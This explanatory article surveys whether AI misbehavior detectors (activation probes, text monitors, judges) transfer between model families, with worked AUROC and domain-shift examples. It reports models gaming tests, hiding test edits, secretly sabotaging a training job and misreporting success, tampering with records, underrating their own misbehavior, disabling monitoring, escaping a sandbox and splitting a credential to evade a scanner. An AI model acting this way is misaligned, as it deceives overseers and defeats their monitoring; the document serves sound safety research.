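# Model-specific failure signatures and whether misbehavior detectors transfer between model families

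## Detectors, model families and what it means to transfer

A misbehavior detector is any system that scores an AI model's activity for misbehavior, such as cheating on a task, deceiving a user or breaking a rule. People usually build a detector from examples of one model's behavior. The detector transfers if it keeps its accuracy on a different model without new labeled examples from that model.

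A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tests on it and revises the code when the tests fail. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and allowed it up to three turns to make the tests pass. In one version of the task, the agent could also edit the tests, and it sometimes deleted the test that exposed a bug instead of fixing the bug.

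Three detectors checked these runs. A probe read Qwen3-8B's internal activations as it generated code. A text monitor, Qwen3-8B prompted to look for cheating, read text. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared the original tests with the final ones, examined the code and test results, and put each run into one of eight categories. Jiang and colleagues treated the judge's labels as correct and measured the other two detectors against them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, their main probe scored 0.987 and the text monitor 0.785. The text monitor did badly only where the agent could edit the tests, scoring 0.672. It scored 0.995 where the agent could cheat only in its own code.

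These figures partly measure agreement with GPT-5.4, so its verdicts needed checking. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of about 107,000 runs, and a human auditor agreed on 97% of 305 runs.

When the same researchers moved on to a larger model, Qwen3-14B, they fitted a new probe on that model's activations instead of reusing the earlier one.

### What each detector reads

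A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These numbers go through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them and passes the result to the next. The numbers at a given layer are called the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

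score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The probe flags a case if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Training means finding weights that give high scores to labeled bad cases and low scores to harmless ones. One simple method is to subtract the average activations of the harmless cases from those of the bad cases and use the difference as the weights.

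A transcript has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine their scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple option of averaging them. It also proposes using only the highest-scoring tokens, so that a short harmful passage does not get lost in a long document. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In the coding study, the probe added about 3 milliseconds per run and the text monitor about 36. Google DeepMind now runs probes on Gemini, its main model, to catch users who ask for help with cyberattacks. Those probes target misuse by a person rather than misbehavior by the model, but the method is the same.

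A text monitor reads what the model writes and does. For many current models this includes a chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 that the monitor OpenAI runs on its own coding agents sees the whole conversation, the chain of thought, and every call to an outside tool and its result. Some text monitors are ordinary language models with a prompt, and others are specially trained. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-billion-parameter monitor that takes a chain of thought and a description of the behavior to look for, and returns a probability. They used the same threshold for all eleven categories they tested.

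A judge is a language model used to grade or compare outputs. Judges and text monitors are similar, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that researchers often treat monitors as a kind of judge. In practice, a monitor watches activity and raises alarms, while a judge gives grades or preferences, which may then serve as labels for training another detector, as GPT-5.4's did.

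### Families, sources and targets

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage of architecture, data and training, such as Qwen or Llama. The boundaries between families are not sharp, and where a researcher draws them can change the result. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) transferred probes for unsafe replies among six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral lines. Pairs with the same family name, such as two Qwen2.5 models, averaged 0.849 on the scale above, against 0.808 for all other pairs. This advantage disappeared when they used a coarser grouping, with Llama and Mistral in one group and Qwen in the other.

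A detector is built on a source model and later applied to a target model. A transfer score is hard to interpret without a baseline from a native detector, which is trained and tested on the same model. For example, on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, a probe for unsafe replies that came from another model scored 0.669, which looks poor, but a native probe scored only 0.731. A transferred probe that predicts whether a math solution will be correct scored 0.524, while a native one scored 0.787, so the target model did contain the information and the transferred probe missed nearly all of it.

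Researchers often express transfer as the share of above-chance performance that a detector keeps, which is the transferred score minus 0.5, divided by the native score minus 0.5. By this measure, the unsafe-reply probe kept about 73% and the math probe about 8%.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

These examples use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. Five invented transcripts are enough to calculate it. The last column gives the same detector's scores on five matching transcripts from a second model, where its scores run 1.5 points higher.

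| Transcript | What the agent did | Score, source model | Score, target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deleted a test | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| B | Honest | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| C | Hard-coded the answers | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| D | Honest | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| E | Honest | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Two bad transcripts and three good ones make six pairs. A outscores all three honest runs. C outscores D and E but loses to B. That is five pairs out of six in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

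Someone has to pick a threshold for raising alarms. At 3.0 on the source model, the detector flags only A. Its true positive rate, the share of bad cases it catches, is one in two. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is zero. At 2.0, it catches both cheats but also flags B, so its false positive rate rises to one in three. Some studies report the miss rate instead, which is one minus the true positive rate.

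On the target model, the five runs rank in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the threshold of 3.0, which gave no false alarms before, now flags an honest run. If the scores had shifted down by 1.5 instead, the same threshold would have flagged nothing, and there would have been no alarm to reveal the problem.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many bad cases at the threshold people would use in practice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of bad cases at a 5% false-positive rate. On 10,000 runs of an agent that cheats 0.9% of the time, this monitor would catch about 58 of the 90 cheats and raise about 496 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in ten would be real.

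Rare misbehavior also makes the measurement unreliable. Bakker and Louizos tested on 200 prompts at a time, and only about 1% of one newer model's replies were unsafe, or around two per test. One test set had no unsafe replies, so its AUROC was undefined.

### Four things to carry over

"The detector transfers" can mean at least four things, and they come apart in practice.

AUROC measures ranking, so it stays high if bad cases still tend to score above good ones, even when the scores themselves shift. For this reason, *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), separates changes in ranking from changes in detection at a chosen threshold.

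A detector's threshold transfers less well than its ranking of examples. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and tested a probe on kinds of text it had not been fitted on. The ranking held up moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.728 against 0.849 for probes fitted to each kind, but with the old threshold, false positive rates went as high as 77% to 94%. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one set of harmless prompts, then applied it to a set of safe prompts that look unsafe. A probe carried over from another model gave 31% false alarms and a native probe gave 27%, so most of the increase came from the change of prompts. The choice of model can matter as well. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity that raised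 no alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models during calibration. When the task formats changed, it flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of the other's.

Resetting a threshold is fairly easy because it takes only harmless examples of the right kind. When Alpman and Altun did this, the false alarm rate returned to about 5%, and the transferred probe caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the native probe.

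Transferring a detector's weights means using the same trained detector on another model. A text monitor's weights need no conversion, because every model produces text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) counts this as an advantage of text-level guardrails. A probe's weights, however, are specific to one model's activations. Another model's activation vectors may have a different length, and even when the lengths match, the same position need not represent the same thing in both models. Bakker and Louizos copied safety probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same depth and width, and got an average AUROC of 0.497, about chance. Moving a probe therefore requires some translation between the two models' activations.

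If the original labeled texts still exist, a developer can run them through the new model, collect the activations and train a native probe. Alpman and Altun, whose paper is about transferring weights, say that this takes few resources and is usually the better choice. They consider transferred weights useful when the texts are gone, when privacy rules restrict access to them, or when they belong to an outside vendor.

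Old labels don't always hold for a new model, however. A label such as "this prompt asks for something harmful" stays true whichever model reads the prompt, but "the model changed its answer to please the user" is a fact about one model. Alpman and Altun compared labels of the second kind across models on the same prompts and found an agreement of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. For misbehavior of this kind, the old examples need new labels from the target model.

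### A new model or a new task

Studies often change the model and the task together, so a single score cannot show which change hurt the detector's performance. Bakker and Louizos separated the two by training probes to recognize unsafe replies, using prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and testing each combination. For transfers to a new model, the table shows the result after they picked the most promising source model without using labels from the target.

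| Tested on | Same model, same prompt set | New model, same prompt set | Same model, other prompt set | New model, other prompt set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.796 |

On Toxic-chat, changing the training prompts reduced detector performance more than four times as much as changing the model did. On BeaverTails, the two changes reduced it by about the same amount. If a study reported only the last column, readers might blame the new model for losses that had little to do with it.

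Detectors can also do worse on new kinds of misbehavior. Working only with Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on some kinds of cheating and tested it on others. The probe scored 0.99 on unfamiliar tricks inside the solution code, but only 0.76 to 0.82 on unfamiliar test tampering. Yang and colleagues trained a text monitor on 153,581 examples and found that it improved mostly on misbehavior similar to the training data. Each model has its own failure signature, meaning the pattern of when and how it misbehaves, so a new target model often brings new kinds of cheating. This makes it hard to separate transfer between models from transfer between kinds of misbehavior outside a controlled experiment.

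### Why developers want transfer

Developers replace their models every few months and alter them in between. Duan trained probes on two open models, then updated the models in routine ways while keeping the probes fixed. Compressing a model by storing its numbers at lower precision rarely hurt the probes' performance. Light fine-tuning, a short round of further training, lowered their AUROC by 0.05 or more in over 43% of cases, even though the underlying models were the same.

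New labeled examples are slow to collect because misbehavior is rare. Under a neutral prompt, Jiang and colleagues saw shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 runs, or about 36 examples. To get more, they told the agent to pass the tests by any means necessary, and collected over 34,000 examples of cheating. The detectors still scored 0.96 to 1.00 on runs without that instruction, so the method seems sound for Qwen3-8B. But it required GPT-5.4 to label 136,900 runs individually. To train detectors for behavior like this on each new model, a developer would have to find a prompt that elicits it and repeat the labeling.

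## How models differ in the way they misbehave

A model's failure signature is the pattern of when and how it misbehaves. It includes which situations trigger the misbehavior, when in the task it happens, how the model does it, what traces it leaves, and how the model describes what it did. Traces can be visible, like an edited file or a sentence in the model's written reasoning, or internal, like patterns in its activations.

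*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured most of these parts for Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, using tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). Each task asked for one short function, but its tests contradicted either the instructions or each other, so no correct solution could pass and any pass was a cheat. The table describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the timing figures also include eight cheats by Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

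| Part | Claude Sonnet 5.5 on impossible tasks |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Cheated on 39 of 90 tasks with one altered test, and on none of 90 tasks with tests that contradicted each other |
| Timing | Typically at the fourth turn; 16 of 55 cheats came before the model had run any test |
| Method | Always a special case in the code that fits the impossible test |
| Traces | The special case itself, usually with no explanation |
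| Own account | Mentioned the special case in 0 of 47 cheats while working, and in all 47 when asked for a final report |

In three runs, Sonnet edited the test file, ran the tests and restored the file in its next step, so the final files showed no trace of the edits. Ghosh found them only because a log the agent couldn't access had recorded every action.

### Signature, rate and writing style

A misbehavior rate measures how often a model misbehaves. It is an average over different kinds of task:

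R = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

Each q is the share of tasks of one kind, and each r is the model's cheating rate on that kind. Sonnet cheated on 43.3% of the tasks with one altered test and 0% of the contradictory ones. The tasks were split evenly between the two kinds, so its overall rate was 21.7%. If all the tasks had been contradictory, its overall rate would have been 0%. The overall rate R therefore depends on which tasks the tester chooses. The pattern of the r's, meaning which situations trigger cheating, is part of the signature.

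Features such as word choice and formatting form a writing-style fingerprint that identifies which model wrote a text. Unlike a failure signature, this fingerprint also appears in harmless runs.

Suppose models A and B each cheat on 20 of the same 100 tasks. A edits the tests in its third turn, and its reasoning mentions the edit. B works until its 25th turn, then hard-codes the answers and reports that all tests pass. Their cheating rates are the same, but their failure signatures differ because they cheat in different ways and at different times. Rewriting A's prose to sound like B's would make their styles match too, but it wouldn't change how or when either model cheats.

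Which detectors work also depends on this difference. A program that compares the test files before and after the run would catch all of A's cheats and none of B's, and so would a text monitor that looks for stated intentions to cheat. A monitor that looks for false statements might also miss B's cheats, because the tests do pass. A developer who tried the first two detectors only on A would measure perfect accuracy, but the detectors would then miss every cheat by B.

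### Similar rates, different methods

Different models can cheat at similar rates. Zhong and colleagues made impossible tasks from real software projects with many files. On the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

Claude Opus 4 sorted the successful cheats into four methods: editing the tests, special-casing them, redefining "equals" so that any comparison succeeds, and keeping a hidden record (such as a count of calls) so that the same input gives different outputs. GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their cheats. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

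These models also responded to different safeguards. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, which relied on editing them. Letting the model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

Models from different families can share a signature, as Claude and Qwen3-Coder did in favoring the same method. The three Claude 5.5 models in Ghosh's study cheated at different rates but in the same way, the reverse of the GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 case. Sonnet cheated on 21.7% of impossible tasks, Opus on 2.8% and Haiku on 1.7%, and all three always special-cased when they cheated. Claude models did edit tests in the 2025 results, but a difference in tasks could explain the change, because those results come from large software projects and Ghosh used single-function tasks.

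### Simulations across six developers

Coding tests cover only one kind of misbehavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, published by Anthropic in July 2026) compared models from six developers on a wider range of misbehavior. It placed the models in simulated workplaces, with an AI auditor playing the other people, and ran each scenario 20 times per model. GPT-5.5 then classified the transcripts.

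In the first scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. The company is about to run a training job that would remove another model's capacity for introspection, and the agent has already objected. In the second, a startup founder asks for help with company records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result after its leaders tell the agent to drop the matter. The table shows how many of 20 runs had each outcome for selected models.

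| Model | Secretly sabotaged the training job | Interfered but told the team | Tampered with the founder's records | Leaked the safety result outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
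| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The models' safety ranking depends on the scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training job in 19 runs but tampered with records in 6, while Grok 4.3 interfered in 3 and tampered in 19. The training-job scenario tests whether a model acts against its instructions, and the records scenario tests whether it follows harmful ones. A monitor built on Grok's failures would therefore be based on many examples of obedient record tampering and almost none of sabotage. The two Gemini models also differ a great deal from each other.

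One Gemini 3.1 Pro run shows a full failure signature. The model reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, so it should intervene subtly. Before the job started, it planted a file of zeros that the training program would load instead of the real data. The job then ran for three hours and changed nothing. Gemini reported success without mentioning the file, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked specific questions about the run. A monitor reading the model's reasoning could have found ample evidence of the sabotage, but the status report contained none.

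The same model can also behave differently from run to run. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 altered the records in one run, refused to send the misleading notice in another, and warned investors from the founder's laptop in a third. A signature therefore has to describe how often each behavior occurs, which can't be determined from a single transcript.

Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they told the judges that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the error rate of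 Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, so the stated use of the label caused most of the errors. The transcripts all involved refusals that Claude models tend to see as morally important, and judges from other developers might mislabel transcripts about other issues in the same way.

The differences between models are also uncertain. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate as high as about 16%. The researchers also developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models, which could inflate those models' rates. They tuned the sabotage scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 runs and secretly in none, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain why Gemini interfered secretly.

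### What models say about their own misbehavior

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the last part of the signature, the model's own account. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on prompts designed to cause mild misbehavior. Some were math and science questions with a hint at the answer, sometimes presented as leaked material. Others asked for advice and included a personal detail, such as the user's age, that might bias the reply. Each model had tools for reporting itself to an AI or human monitor. GPT-5 read the full sessions and decided which cases deserved a report.

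When reporting was optional, the models reported on average about 16% of the cases that warranted a report. Requiring at least one tool call raised the figure to 87%, and rewarding tool calls raised it to 147%, which means there were more reports than cases that warranted one. The extra reports were nearly all about minor or harmless behavior. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, but the models labeled 474 of those as low, and none gave any case a high rating. A developer who read only the reports marked medium or high would have missed nearly all 478.

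All four models played down the severity of their misbehavior, but they differed in other ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 correctly labeled their use of leaked hints as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) about 95% to 99% of the time. In the main setup, gpt-oss-120b used that label only 32% of the time and usually called the behavior sycophancy (undue deference to the user). The two labels are close here because the reward hacking and sycophancy cases used the same problems and differed only in how the hint was presented.

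In another test, the tools failed on the first two attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then turned monitoring off in 47% of runs with one AI and one human monitor, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. The prompt rewarded any tool call, including one that turned monitoring off, so in some of those runs the model may have been collecting an easy reward without intending to avoid oversight.

A model's account also depends heavily on how people ask for it. In the final question, Ghosh asked the model to describe what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. Sonnet 5.5 went from mentioning none of its cheats to admitting all of them. The 16% figure comes from different models and a different kind of misbehavior, so the two results don't conflict. Together they mean that a description of a signature should include the wording of the question.

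### Misbehavior later in long tasks

On Ghosh's short tasks, cheating came early, often as soon as the model saw the impossible test. Longer tasks allow misbehavior that never appears in short tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

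In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then published the result.

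In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. It said in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that checked one action at a time could still have missed it, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

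Both incidents suggest that misbehavior now appears later in a task. The trigger also changed, as this model began looking for ways around barriers that had stopped older models. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, which is another reason to expect late failures. The company paused access, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The report gives no rates or timings, so the size of the shift is unknown.

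### What fixes a signature

Training can change a signature even when the underlying model stays the same. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on a different set of bad answers. Some sets contained wrong advice on one subject, such as health or car repair, and another contained insecure code. The copies then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

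The researchers scored each copy on several categories of bad behavior and called the result its misalignment profile. The profiles differed with the training data:

- Copies trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy.
- Copies trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.
- Copies trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often than copies trained on obviously wrong advice, and gave fewer absurd answers.

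The copies also differed internally. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate components linked to sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice activated one linked to understatement. But one component, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned copy and perfectly separated them from the aligned ones. So models with different signatures may still share an internal trace that a detector could use. But all of these copies came from GPT-4o, so the result is only weak evidence about transfer to another family.

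Training also affects how often models misbehave. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. R1-Zero exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for V3. The models' later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

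Different starting models can learn different habits from similar training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes models that first learned about several ways to cheat and then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B settled mainly on a trick involving conftest, a settings file for a common testing tool, while Google's Gemma-3-12B mainly used one that involves exiting the program early.

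An AI agent's working habits seem to depend more on the model than on the task. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored 119 research runs by AI agents on six traits, such as whether the agent keeps refining one idea or tries new ones. For the median trait, the choice of model explained 43% of the variation and the task explained 7%. These traits describe ordinary work, so the result is only indirect evidence of stable differences in misbehavior.

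### Could the tests create the differences?

Reported differences in how often models misbehave could well come from the prompt, the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) or chance. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests, cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. On another set of impossible tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3's only from above 85% to 33%. A ranking of these two models would therefore depend on which prompt the tester chose.

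Methods appear to be more stable. Zhong and colleagues found no significant difference in cheating methods between a simple scaffold and one with more tools. When Ghosh's added sentences reduced Sonnet's cheating, the remaining cheats still relied on special-casing. Ordinary mistakes show a similar pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the same types of error dominated across 6,028 runs, whether models used their developer's own scaffold or a common one. But the common scaffold gave models less chance to check and correct their work, which made them more vulnerable on tasks that needed it.

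Chance and labeling errors can also make a model appear to have a failure signature it doesn't have. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), o3 at first seemed prone to answering without reading the files, with 20 such cases, but a later version of the test found only 3. The same study used two automatic methods to label failures, and their labels overlapped by only about a third. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of systems of several AI agents, found that AI judges given the same outputs can disagree about what went wrong.

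Transcripts from everyday use don't involve artificial scenarios, but people give different models different jobs, and many jobs contain no test or review to evade. Differences in job difficulty can also mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which longer runs seemed more likely to fail, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for difficulty.

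A fair comparison needs the same tasks, prompts, tools and time limits for every model, and scenarios that were not tuned on any one of them. Researchers should then repeat the comparison with a second prompt and a second scaffold to see which differences remain. People, or judge models from several families, should also check the labels.

The hardest requirement to meet is the number of runs, because only runs with misbehavior show how a model misbehaves. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 5 times in 180 runs. All 180 runs help measure its rate of cheating, and they are enough to show that the rate is low, but 5 examples are too few to describe how it cheats. At that rate, collecting 50 examples would take about 1,800 runs.

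## Why a detector can fail on a new model

A detector built on one model can fail on another for several different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

Some of these reasons apply to any classifier used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives them standard definitions. In its notation, x is the classifier's input and y is the correct label, so P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y|x) is the chance of a label given an input.

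### Five causes

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a text monitor was trained on the output of a model that reasons in short English paragraphs, and the new model writes pages of terse notes, partly in Chinese. A plan to delete a failing test still counts as cheating, but the monitor has rarely seen one written this way and may miss it. Detectors that rely on incidental features, such as prompt length, are especially vulnerable to this shift.

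In prevalence shift, P(y) changes, but bad cases and harmless cases each look the same as before. The detector's true and false positive rates stay the same, but the share of its alarms that are real changes. For example, the two DeepSeek models in Thaman's study exploited shortcuts in 0.6% and 13.9% of cases. If a detector caught 37% of bad cases and flagged 1% of harmless ones, about 18% of its alarms would be real on the first model and about 86% on the second.

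In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same evidence no longer indicates misbehavior with the same probability. For example, the source model might open the test file only when it is about to cheat, while the new model opens it at the start of every job to learn what the code should do. Alpman and Altun found a real case in sycophancy, where the same prompt often deserves different labels on different models. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest type of shift that researchers had tackled. They described cases where the inputs and their meaning both change as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". A new model can easily change both, although some labeled examples from it make the problem much easier.

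Differences in internal coordinates between models affect only probes. Suppose two models have just two activations each, and cheating raises the first from 0 to 3 in model A but raises the second in model B. A probe with weights (1, 0) works perfectly on A, but on B it reads a number unrelated to cheating. Fine-tuning can cause a milder version of this problem within one model. When Duan fine-tuned models and their old probes got worse, retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, without labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair.

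The last cause is that misbehavior may leave no trace for the detector to find. A monitor that looks for stated intentions to cheat would have found none while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was special-casing tests. Traces in a model's activations can also be faint. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Bakker and Louizos found that a probe trained on the same model it was tested on scored 0.960 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.682 for one with 1 billion. Probes transferred to the small model scored near chance. Translating the activations better could have helped little, because even the small model's own probe found only a weak signal.

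If a native detector succeeds, the trace must be present in the target model, as the native math probe showed for GPT-OSS-20B. But this doesn't show whether a different probe could have worked on both the source and target models.

### A limit on the error after transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new setting. Their measure of error is the share of cases where the classifier's verdict differs from the correct label. They consider a whole class of rules, such as all linear probes, and the limit holds for every rule h in the class:

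ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus half the divergence between the two input distributions, plus λ.

The divergence depends on the class of rules. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. λ is the lowest combined source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 10%.

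The proof compares h with the ideal rule, the one that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where the ideal rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the ideal rule's error on the target, both rules' errors on the source, and half the divergence gives the limit.

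A large λ means that no rule in the class does well on both models, which can happen even when misbehavior is easy to detect on each. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example that is easy to adapt to misbehavior. Suppose a detector reads one number from 0 to 1, such as how much a model discusses the tests in its reasoning, and both models' numbers are spread evenly over that range. Model A discusses the tests more when it cheats, so all its cheats fall above 0.5, while Model B discusses them less when it cheats, so all its cheats fall below 0.5.

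For each model, a native detector with a cutoff at 0.5 makes no errors. A shared detector must label each value the same way for both models, so every label is right for one model and wrong for the other. Its two error rates therefore always add up to 100%, and λ is 1. The divergence is zero because the two models' inputs look identical overall, but the detector built on A would get every one of B's runs wrong.

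In Zhao and colleagues' original version, the source inputs run from −1 to 0 and the target inputs from 1 to 2. A single rule that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both perfectly. The conflict appears only after a transformation makes the two ranges coincide. Making two models' activations look alike before moving a probe can likewise erase the difference that a shared rule needs. In the example with the tests, telling the detector which model it is reading would solve the problem.

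The limit is less useful in practice than it looks. Measuring λ usually requires at least some labeled data from the target, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), and people transfer detectors because they lack such data.

The limit is also only an upper bound on the error. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Different models often have recognizable styles, so this classifier may succeed almost every time. Half the divergence is then close to 100%, and the limit allows almost any error rate. The detector might still transfer well if it ignores style. A more flexible class of rules can lower λ, but it doesn't solve this problem because it can raise the divergence and never lower it. For probes, the formula also assumes that both models' activations already share a coordinate system.

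Error rate is a poor measure of a detector when misbehavior is rare. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, a detector that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.1%. One that catches 37 of the 100 and flags 1% of the harmless transcripts has an error rate of about 1.1%, so it looks ten times worse.

### How a good ranking can give bad alarms

AUROC avoids that problem because it compares bad cases with harmless ones regardless of how rare the bad ones are, but it doesn't take the threshold into account. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 on harmless transcripts and 2 on bad ones. A random bad score minus a random harmless one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. This difference is positive 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92.

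The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a 1% false alarm rate. The table shows the daily results for 99,900 harmless transcripts and 100 bad ones if every score on a new model is 1 point higher or lower.

| Scores on the new model | AUROC | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.92 | 1.0% | about 1,000 | 37 of 100 |
| All 1 point higher | 0.92 | 9.2% | about 9,200 | 75 of 100 |
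| All 1 point lower | 0.92 | 0.04% | about 43 | 9 of 100 |

With higher scores, the detector catches twice as many bad cases, but reviewers have to read about 8,200 more false alarms a day, which they would notice at once. Lower scores are more dangerous because the detector appears to improve. Alarms fall from over 1,000 a day to about 50, and the share that are real rises from one in 28 to roughly one in six, but the detector misses 91 of the 100 bad cases.

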